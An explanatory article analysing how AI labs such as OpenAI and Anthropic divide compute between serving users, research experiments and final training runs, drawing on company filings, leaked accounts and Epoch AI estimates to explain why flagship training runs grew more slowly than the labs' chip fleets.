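# How AI labs divide compute between experiments, inference and the final training run

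## What a lab uses its compute for, and the gap to be explained

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop large AI models and run them for customers. Both activities need data centres full of specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, and the rest are comparable chips that Google, Amazon and others design. "Compute" means this computing capacity or its use, and can be measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI".

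A lab has to divide its compute, and outsiders see little of how it does so. Between 2023 and 2025, the total compute of the leading labs grew many times over. Yet most flagships, the models that labs present as their most capable, took little more compute to train than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The new chips may have gone to other work, but judging whether they did requires knowing what that work is.

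### Training, inference and the other uses

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict how a text continues. Training sets these parameters. The training program feeds a batch of text through the model, measures how far the predictions were from the real continuations, calculates what small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, repeats this over an enormous amount of text and other data. Post-training then turns the model into something people can use. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

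Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but every further answer needs more. Inference for customers and free users is called serving. Labs also use inference during training, to generate attempts in reinforcement learning and to produce synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes how such methods have blurred the boundaries between the old stages of a model's life. A lab's figures for "inference" may therefore cover only serving, or may also include inference used in training.

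All compute not used for serving is research compute, which most of the literature calls R&D compute. It includes the final training run, which is the pre-training and post-training that together produce the released version of a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) list what else a lab spends compute on before that run begins: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work, and models that are never made public. An experiment here means a run that a lab makes to learn something and does not release. Smaller products also use research compute. Epoch AI's count of OpenAI's releases from spring 2024 to spring 2025 includes the cheap model GPT-4o mini, the video generator Sora Turbo and several updates to GPT-4o, each with its own final run.

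These uses only partly compete for the same chips. Friar describes training on premium hardware and serving high-volume work on cheaper machines, so a chip freed from serving may be poorly suited to a flagship model's training run.

The line between an experiment and the final run is partly a convention, but EU regulators have to draw it because the AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which compute counts towards that threshold. The Commission generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Exploratory research and failed experiments do not count, because they improve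 the model only through what people learn from them. The compute used to train a "parent" model is also excluded when the developer distils that model's abilities into a smaller one. This exclusion affects comparisons between flagships, because a lab could train a very large model, keep it in-house, distil it, and release a flagship with a low official compute figure.

### The arithmetic of a training run

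The size of a run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a simple step such as one addition or multiplication. Four quantities give it:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful model arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, exchange results with one another or sit idle after a fault.

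For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The A100's successor, the H100, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Transformer quotes an estimate that the H100 is about three times as good as the A100, which puts the A100 near 330 trillion. At 35% utilisation, the upper end of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, 25,000 × 3.3×10^14 × 0.35 × 8.2 million seconds (95 days) comes to about 2.4×10^25 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, the total would be 1.7×10^25. A round 2×10^25 is good enough for comparisons.

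The same formula can be used to convert FLOP into cost. A run of 2×10^25 FLOP on H100s at 35% utilisation takes about 16 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $32 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu also convert FLOP into cost, but they warn that spending is not proportional to FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle between runs and after failed jobs, and reinforcement learning has low utilisation because much of it is inference. A dollar spent on research therefore tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on final pre-training, so a final run's share of the FLOP will usually be larger than its share of the money.

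Number formats can also make compute comparisons misleading. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The H100's peak for 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit peak. If one lab trains in 8 bits and another in 16, the first can report twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same number of weeks.

### The growth of OpenAI's fleet

OpenAI is the only leading lab that has published its total capacity over several years, which it reported in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. Friar gives 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats these as year-end figures and converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed.

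| End of year | Power, disclosed by OpenAI | H100-equivalents, estimated by Epoch AI | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 920 |

Power grew by a factor of 9.5 over the two years, and computing capacity by a factor of about 17. Capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt, as the ratio in the last column shows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how power is converted to computing capacity. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shortly before. It divides the added power among the chip types and adds up the chips' peak 8-bit speeds. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200,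 from the next generation, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s.

The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Epoch's 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures cover whole buildings, including cooling, rather than just the computing equipment. OpenAI also appears to have rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. This hardly affects the 1.9 GW figure but leaves the 2023 figure uncertain by a quarter, so rounding alone means the seventeenfold growth could be anywhere from about 14 to 23 times. Epoch checked its estimate against OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This method gives almost the same fleet for the end of 2025, 1.64 million, but a larger one for the end of 2024, 506,000, which reduces growth during 2025 from four and a half times to a little over three.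 Both estimates probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could add up to a quarter. OpenAI has little say over those chips and could not move them to research.

Compute at the other labs also seems to have grown, though the only figures are outside estimates with wide margins of error. Epoch estimates that during 2025 Anthropic went from about 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and Google DeepMind from about 420,000 to 1.58 million.

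A fleet is the number of chips a lab has on a given date, while a training run uses chip-time on part of that fleet over a few months. Dividing one by the other without saying how causes much confusion. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its very large model of early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate that year, it had about 200,000 H100-equivalents by the summer, and a run on 70,000 chips would have occupied roughly a third of them. The same 70,000 chips would be 18% of the year-end fleet. If the run lasted 120 days, it used about 11% of all the chip-time OpenAI had in 2024. All three percentages are correct, but only the last can be compared with a year's spending.

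Announced capacity also differs from the capacity a lab has running. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company has secured more than 10 GW in the United States. A few months earlier, it had less than a fifth of that running.

### The gap, and a test for explanations

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and September 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. These figures are estimates because the labs don't publish training compute for their closed models.

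Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, some 25 times as much as GPT-4. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold a year, nearly the same pace as these record runs, though data on closed models are thin after early 2025. But the models with the most training compute were often not the best ones. Epoch estimates that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, yet it did not clearly beat its rivals. The question is therefore why the labs with the best models did not use far larger runs to train them.

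The size of the gap depends on which dates are compared. OpenAI developed o3, which it previewed in December 2024, on its 2024 fleet, and by the end of that year the fleet was less than four times as large as a year earlier. On that comparison, a model with nearly three times GPT-4's compute hardly lags behind the fleet's growth. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before March 2023, when its fleet was presumably well below 103,000 H100-equivalents, and Friar's figures do not go back that far. The gap was widest for the models of 2025, because steady growth would have brought the fleet to about eight times its end-of-2023 size by the middle of 2025, shortly before GPT-5 appeared.

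The gap may have narrowed soon after. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, estimates that the first much larger models to also use every current technique appeared in late 2025. Another post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that two 2026 flagship models, Anthropic's Mythos and a model code-named Spud, were each trained with about 10^27 FLOP, fifty times as much as GPT-4. Neither estimate is based on company figures. The second assumes 8-bit training, which alone accounts for a factor of two if GPT-4 was trained in 16-bit.

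How could a fleet grow so much faster than the runs made on it? It is tempting to answer that the final run is only a small part of what a lab does. Denain and Wu put it at roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. But a small share cannot explain slow growth, as one line of arithmetic shows:

**growth of the run = growth of the fleet × change in the run's share**

A lab that gives its flagship's final run 5% of its compute, and goes on giving it 5%, will have a run seventeen times as large once its fleet has grown seventeenfold. The same holds for 1% or 50%. For the run to grow only threefold over that period, its share must fall to less than a fifth of what it was, from 10% to under 2%, say. So the evidence that bears on the lag is evidence of change: the share in one year against the share in another, measured in the same way. (Strictly, the equation is about chip-time. If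 utilisation drops, perhaps because reinforcement learning takes up more of the run, FLOP will grow more slowly than chip-time does.)

The final training run's share of a lab's compute can fall because other work takes up more of it. The lab may have more users to serve, run more experiments, or split its final-run budget between several models. In the last case, each run stays small even if final runs as a group keep their share. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

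The delay between training and release has a different effect. If a lab's fleet of chips quadruples every year, a training run six months before release can use half as many chips as one at release. A constant delay therefore makes every run smaller but doesn't change the growth from one run to the next. Delay can produce a lag only if it lengthens, or if the analyst compares today's fleet with a model trained on last year's.

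Or the lab may have decided that a larger run was not worth making because it had found a cheaper way to build a better model. In the accounts this looks the same as crowding out, since the run's share falls either way. Given more chips, a lab whose flagship run was crowded out would enlarge that run, while a lab that preferred a smaller run would use them for something else.

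## Separating the cost of serving users from the cost of research

If serving users has crowded out the final training run, serving must have taken a growing share of the labs' compute. No leading lab publishes that share, but labs have to show investors what they spend, and outsiders can use those accounts to estimate it fairly closely. OpenAI's accounts are public only through leaks. Anthropic published its own on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public, and amended it a week later. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, filed its prospectus in May.

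### From total spending to research compute

Company accounts group costs by purpose, so a lab's spending on chips is split across several lines and mixed with salaries and other expenses. Cost of revenue is what the company spends to deliver its product to paying customers, which for an AI lab is mainly inference. Research and development (R&D) includes compute for experiments and training, and researchers' pay. Sales and marketing may also include some compute, because a lab can treat free access to its chatbot as a way of winning customers.

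To separate serving from research, an analyst can take four steps:

1. Find the total spent on compute in the period, whichever lines it appears in. Some companies report this total. For others, a leaked or reported cloud bill has to do.
2. Subtract the cost of serving paying customers. Cost of revenue is usually the closest published figure.
3. Subtract the inference that free users receive, if cost of revenue leaves it out.
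4. Treat the rest as research compute. It includes inference for the lab's own staff.

In short:

**research compute = total compute spending − cost of revenue − free users' inference**

Neither subtraction is exact. Cost of revenue usually includes non-inference costs, such as customer support and payment fees, so subtracting all of it makes research look smaller than it is. Overlooking free users makes research look larger than it is, and for a chatbot with a large free audience, this error can be much bigger than the first.

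### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic is the easiest case because it reports its spending on compute and infrastructure as one total for all its work. That total was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Its reported cost of revenue in the same periods was $1.02 billion and $2.38 billion.

The cost of serving free users has to be estimated. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the cost of free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, at no more than $119 million in the first half of 2025 and $640 million in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least $1.20 billion for research and internal use in the first period and $5.93 billion in the second. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of compute spending in the first period and 27% in the second, or 49% and 34% with free users included.

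The fall in the share is probably real, even if the levels are somewhat off. These figures are upper limits, so the true share could have stayed level while the limit fell, but this is unlikely. It would require nearly a third of what the calculation counts as serving in 2025, and none of what it counts in 2026, to be something other than inference.

Anthropic also rents nearly all its compute. *Anthropic's S-1*, a reading of the prospectus in the OnlyCFO newsletter, gives capital spending of only $482 million for the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore records most of the cost of a chip-hour in the period when it has use of the chip, so the total is a fair measure of the compute available at the time.

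An analyst who treated all of Anthropic's R&D line as compute would put research at 80% of spending, while the better method gives a minimum of 66%. OnlyCFO calculates that moving half of R&D into cost of revenue would cut Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, from 85% to about 55.5%. On revenue of $16.3 billion, that difference is about $4.9 billion, so the whole R&D line must be about $9.7 billion. Research compute accounts for at least $5.93 billion of that, and salaries, share-based pay and other costs account for up to $3.8 billion.

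Research compute in this sense includes more than training. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, an article on the amended prospectus, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The inference used for that work serves no customer, so it is counted in the remainder along with experiments and training runs.

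Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November extends the totals to the end of September. CNN Chile reports compute spending of $18.808 billion for the first nine months of the year, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports $8.945 billion for the first six. Anthropic therefore spent about $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. It spent about $2.1 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, judging by the nine-month increase of $14.4 billion reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

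Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute bill, under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Tom's Hardware explains that Anthropic buys such compute when demand exceeds the capacity it ordered earlier, so much of it was probably used to serve customers. If all of it was, serving accounted for more than half of the quarter's compute spending. But if each dollar of revenue cost as much to serve as it had in the first half of the year, serving paying customers accounted for only about a quarter. Both remain possible because we have only a total for the quarter, without a cost of revenue.

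### OpenAI in 2024: research compute spread over several years

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents that investors received that September and journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, press reports on these documents put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion, and "research compute" at $1 billion amortised over multiple years. Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years' accounts because the company expects the purchase to stay useful. If OpenAI did this with research compute, the $1 billion in the 2024 accounts is only part of what it spent on it that year.

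Epoch AI assumes a period of two years, so it doubles the figure to $2 billion. It can't tell how OpenAI distinguishes training compute from research compute, so it adds them together. This gives $5 billion for research and training combined and $1.8 billion for inference, which is 26% of the $6.8 billion total.

The result is not very sensitive to the assumption. If the $1 billion is left unadjusted, the total is $5.8 billion and serving's share is 31%. With a three-year period, the total is $7.8 billion and the share is 23%. Doubling probably also overstates 2024 spending slightly under Epoch's own assumption, because half of any research compute that OpenAI bought in 2023 would appear in the 2024 accounts too. If OpenAI spent $0.5 billion on research compute in 2023, a $1 billion charge in 2024 would mean it spent $1.5 billion that year, not $2 billion.

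The documents also predate the end of the year, so their fourth-quarter figures are projections. Epoch AI checks the compute estimate against OpenAI's finances. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and was widely reported to have lost a great deal of money, so its costs must have been well above $4 billion, which is consistent with spending around $6 billion on compute. This check would reveal an error of several billion dollars, but it can't distinguish $5.8 billion from $6.8 billion.

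### OpenAI in 2025: staff costs inside R&D

Epoch AI interprets OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 as split roughly evenly between serving and research. Leaked accounts allow a partial check on this split. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the writer Ed Zitron published the figures from OpenAI's audited statement and that the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, including $7.5 billion in cost of revenue and $19.18 billion in R&D.

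Subtracting the cost of revenue from the cloud bill leaves $8.8 billion for research, or 54% of the bill, which is close to Epoch's even split. Comparing the R&D line with cost of revenue instead would put research at 72% of the two combined. That share is higher because OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 was more than twice the $8.8 billion. Unless the reported cloud bill is far too low, the rest went on things other than rented chips, presumably mostly staff pay, including shares.

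Serving's share could still be well above or below 46%. Cape Fear Advisors note that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, or $6.1 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. If the remaining 19% had nothing to do with compute, serving's share drops to 37%. It would be even lower if part of the payments to Microsoft was a share of OpenAI's revenue rather than rent for chips.

Counting inference for free users, on the other hand, could raise serving's share. OpenAI had about $7.3 billion of costs outside R&D and cost of revenue, and some of that may be inference for people who use ChatGPT without paying. Each billion dollars spent that way would add six percentage points to serving's share. These figures support only a rough range for that share, from somewhat under 40% to somewhat over 50%, though even the low end is above all the estimates for 2024.

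### Models that cloud companies sell

Many customers reach a lab's models through a cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for this business differently. In 2024 Microsoft licensed OpenAI's models and ran them for its own products, such as Copilot and the Azure cloud service. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's $1.8 billion for inference excludes what Microsoft spent running the models. It thinks Microsoft's spending was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents. If the two had spent the same amount, inference would have made up 42% of all spending on compute for OpenAI's models that year. The relevant figure here is still 26%, which leaves out Microsoft's spending, because OpenAI could not have moved Microsoft's chips to research.

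Anthropic sells Claude through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic reports this revenue gross, which means it counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a sales and marketing cost. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while a company that reports net would report $70.

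Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, an analyst note published before the prospectus became public, warned that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to rivals that report net. Gross reporting also makes any ratio that includes revenue, such as gross margin, look better. It doesn't affect serving's share of compute spending, because revenue isn't part of that calculation.

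The fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year, according to Bloomberg figures that Hindustan Times cites. The increase alone equals roughly a third of the marketplaces' revenue of about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, which is a lot for a sales commission, although some of the fees went to other partners. If part of the money pays for chips that the cloud companies provide, some of Anthropic's serving cost is counted in sales and marketing, outside both its cost of revenue and its compute total. If all $2.7 billion paid for those chips, the ceiling on serving's share would rise from 34% to 49%, and the fall since 2025 would disappear.

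That is an outer limit, and probably far from the truth. Tom's Hardware describes cost of revenue as the inference cost of running Claude for paying customers, and does not exclude those who come through a cloud company. The cloud companies may be able to charge a large fee simply because Anthropic depends on them for both customers and chips.

### SpaceX: a company that owns its chips

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made public the finances of a third AI developer, the former xAI, which makes the Grok models. It is now SpaceX's AI division, which also includes the social network X. The division lost $1.56 billion in 2024 and $6.36 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million, as The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*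 reports, so its operating costs were about $3.3 billion.

The AI division's operating costs are a poor guide to what it spends on compute, because SpaceX builds data centres and buys chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. A purchase counts as capital spending and enters operating costs gradually, as depreciation over the equipment's expected working life. The division accounted for 76% of SpaceX's $10.1 billion of capital spending in that quarter, or about $7.7 billion. If SpaceX wrote this off evenly over five years, it would add less than $0.4 billion to each quarter's costs. Operating costs therefore leave out most of the expansion, but counting the full $7.7 billion as one quarter's compute use would greatly exaggerate it, since the chips will run for years.

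Neither figure separates the cost of serving Grok's users from the cost of research, so the analysis can't go past the first of the four steps. SpaceX also rents compute to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the revenue of SpaceX's AI division in early 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the expanded agreement at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic uses these chips for its own research or to serve its own customers, so adding SpaceX's capital spending to Anthropic's compute bill would count them twice.

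### The results side by side

| Company and period | Compute spending | Serving | Research and internal use | Serving's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8bn | $1.8bn | $5.0bn | 26% | Leaked figures, with Epoch AI's assumption on amortisation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3bn | $7.5bn | $8.8bn | 46% | Reported cloud bill and leaked cost of revenue |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33bn | at most $1.14bn | at least $1.20bn | at most 49% | Company disclosure, with Tom's Hardware's estimate for free users |
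| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | at most $3.02bn | at least $5.93bn | at most 34% | Company disclosure, with Tom's Hardware's estimate for free users |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9bn | – | – | – | Company disclosure, by subtraction |
| SpaceX's AI division, first quarter of 2026 | $7.7bn (capital spending) | – | – | – | Company disclosure |

OpenAI's 2024 figure for serving is inference compute from an investor document, while its 2025 figure is a cost of revenue that includes other expenses. Part of the rise from 26% to 46% may come from this change of definition, though counting only payments to Microsoft still gives 37%.

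All these shares are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of compute because the price of a chip-hour varies. If short-term compute cost Anthropic twice as much per chip-hour as the rest in the third quarter, the $5.0 billion spent on it would have been half of the bill but only a third of the compute. If most of that compute also went to customers, serving's share of the chips would have been well below its share of the spending.

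The accounts also depend on a convention about what counts as research. OnlyCFO points out that over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions less than six months old at the end of September. A lab that has to replace its models twice a year to keep its customers could reasonably treat training as a running cost of the service. Accountants nevertheless put model development in R&D, and the accounts don't separate the final training run from other research.

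### Why the share moved in opposite directions

Serving's share is the product of two ratios:

**serving's share of compute = (revenue ÷ compute spending) × (serving cost ÷ revenue)**

The first ratio, revenue per dollar of compute, rose at both labs. OpenAI's went from $0.54 in 2024 to $0.80 in 2025, and Anthropic's went from $0.50 in the first half of 2025 to $1.82 in the first half of 2026. Other things being equal, a lab that sells more relative to its compute has to use a larger share of that compute to serve customers, so this share should have risen at both labs.

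The difference came from the second ratio, the cost of serving a dollar of revenue. It rose from about 49 cents to 57 at OpenAI, while at Anthropic, counting only paying customers, it fell from 88 cents to 15. That drop outweighed the rise in Anthropic's revenue, so serving's share fell.

The accounts give no reason for such a steep fall, but the way Anthropic buys compute explains some of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic ordered its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that the amount stayed fixed whatever the demand in the meantime. Demand then grew faster than Anthropic had planned for. The company says it has consistently had more demand than compute, and Tom's Hardware infers that the chip shortage, as well as greater efficiency, held serving costs down. When a lab can't serve everyone, it can keep its prices up and favour the customers who pay most for each chip-hour.

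Efficiency must have contributed too, since revenue grew fourteenfold while serving costs grew only 2.3-fold. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and improved efficiency, while preserving margins. A lab can lower its price and keep its margin only if its own cost falls. That release came after the period in the table, but earlier releases may have had a similar effect.

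The two companies' customers also pay differently. NDTV Profit reports that usage-based sales made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so when a customer uses Claude more, Anthropic usually earns more. Much of OpenAI's business is ChatGPT, whose users pay either a fixed monthly fee or nothing, so more use adds to OpenAI's costs without always adding to its revenue. This would explain why OpenAI's cost per dollar of revenue did not fall in a year when inference generally became cheaper, but the leaked figures give no way to test that explanation.

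Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, to about $1.72 in the third, based on the amended totals. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the more expensive short-term compute. Price cuts and discounts on new models also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. The low serving share of early 2026 may therefore have resulted partly from a temporary shortage.

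At OpenAI, research fell from 74% of compute spending in 2024 to 50–54% in 2025. If the flagship's final training run kept the same share of the research budget, its share of total compute spending fell by about 30%. That slowed the run's growth, but explaining the gap would take a fall of more than 80%. OpenAI's research spending still rose from $5 billion to more than $8 billion, and a dollar probably bought more computing power in 2025 than in 2024. There is no comparable split for 2023, so a larger shift towards serving users could have happened between 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT's audience was growing quickly.

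Serving users explains none of the lag at Anthropic during the period the prospectus covers. Spending on compute for research and internal use grew fivefold, and its share of all compute spending rose from about half to about two-thirds. If Anthropic's flagship training runs grew more slowly than that spending, the reason must be how it used its research compute.

### Spending to come

OpenAI reportedly expects research's share of its compute spending to rise again. According to a forecast reported in the press, it will spend about $665 billion on compute through 2030, including about $440 billion on training. That is 66% of the total, compared with roughly half in 2025. If "training" here covers research compute in general, OpenAI plans to use about a third of its compute for serving users, near the upper bound on Anthropic's serving share in early 2026. The forecast is weak evidence because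 most of the spending falls in the later years, which OpenAI knows least about. It also assumes that revenue will grow enough to pay for the research.

Anthropic's commitments are firmer but have no such split. Rijo reports that the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile adds that about $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030 and $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. At the third-quarter rate, a year of spending would total about $39 billion, so existing contracts alone imply that spending will nearly double within a year.

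Anthropic's computing capacity should grow faster than its compute bill. Nolan reports that the company intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online. According to Tom's Hardware, either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. Most of the other large contracts, however, oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it has customers for the compute. If demand falls short, it can use the spare chips for research, provided it can still afford them.

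## Estimating the final run's share of research compute

A research bill of several billion dollars is little help in estimating the size of the flagship model's training run. Epoch AI has estimated what OpenAI's final runs cost in 2024, and Denain and Wu later applied much the same method to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies disclosed their spending on research compute as part of listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

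### The procedure

The method compares what a company spent on research compute in a year with what it would have cost to do the final training runs of the models that came out of that year.

1. Take the company's spending on research compute over four quarters.
2. List the models it released in the four quarters that begin one quarter later. A lab pays for training some months before a release, so spending in 2024 goes with models released from April 2024 to March 2025.
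3. Estimate the FLOP of each model's final run, including post-training. If the company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, count the base model's compute only once.
4. Convert the FLOP into dollars.
5. Add up the costs, divide by the research spending, and repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The conversion in the fourth step uses this formula:

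**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour**

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations that one chip completes in an hour, so dividing by it gives chip-hours. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu use the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and instruction tuning.

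Most of the FLOP figures come from Epoch AI's database of AI models. The database's documentation, *Estimation*, explains that developers often do not report such figures straightforwardly, so Epoch has to work them out. Where a company has disclosed too little for a single figure, Denain and Wu use a range.

The fifth step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a utilisation and a price at random from the assumed distributions and calculates the cost of all the final runs, repeating this 50,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. Each draw applies the same utilisation and price to every model, because Denain and Wu regard both as conditions of the market or the period. Errors therefore do not cancel out between models, and the final range is wider than it would be if each model had its own draw.

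### OpenAI in 2024, worked by hand

Epoch AI treats GPT-4.5 differently from OpenAI's other models, because it knows more about the chips and the dates than about the number of operations. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and another analyst's estimate to judge the size of the cluster, and it thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. This gives 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give:

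70,000 chips × 127 days × 24 hours = 213 million chip-hours

213 million chip-hours × $2 = about $430 million

This calculation needs no assumption about utilisation, because a lab pays for a chip whether or not it is busy. The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the bottom of their ranges, and $1.19 billion if all three were at the top. Both are very unlikely, because Epoch gives each input only a 10% chance of being below its range and a 10% chance of being above it. If the three errors are independent and each input is as likely to be twice its middle value as half of it, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million.

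Epoch estimates the other models' costs from their FLOP. The table gives each cost at the middle of Epoch's range, assuming H100s at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. The o-series are OpenAI's reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Epoch AI's range for the final run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | $430m |
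| GPT-4o | 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP | $50m |
| Sora Turbo | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $22m |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $7m |
| Other models, mostly updates to GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | $5m |
| o-series, up to the preview of o3 | 1–30% of the base models' compute | $3m |
| Total | | about $520m |

This rough total is 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, close to the 9.6% that Denain and Wu report from Epoch's full calculation.

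GPT-4.5 accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, so OpenAI's share depends heavily on one run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and it falls in the window only because of the one-quarter delay. Matching 2024 spending with 2024 releases would exclude it and put the share below 2%. When a lab makes one very large run every year or two, its share for a single year depends more on whether that run falls inside the window than on the lab's usual practice.

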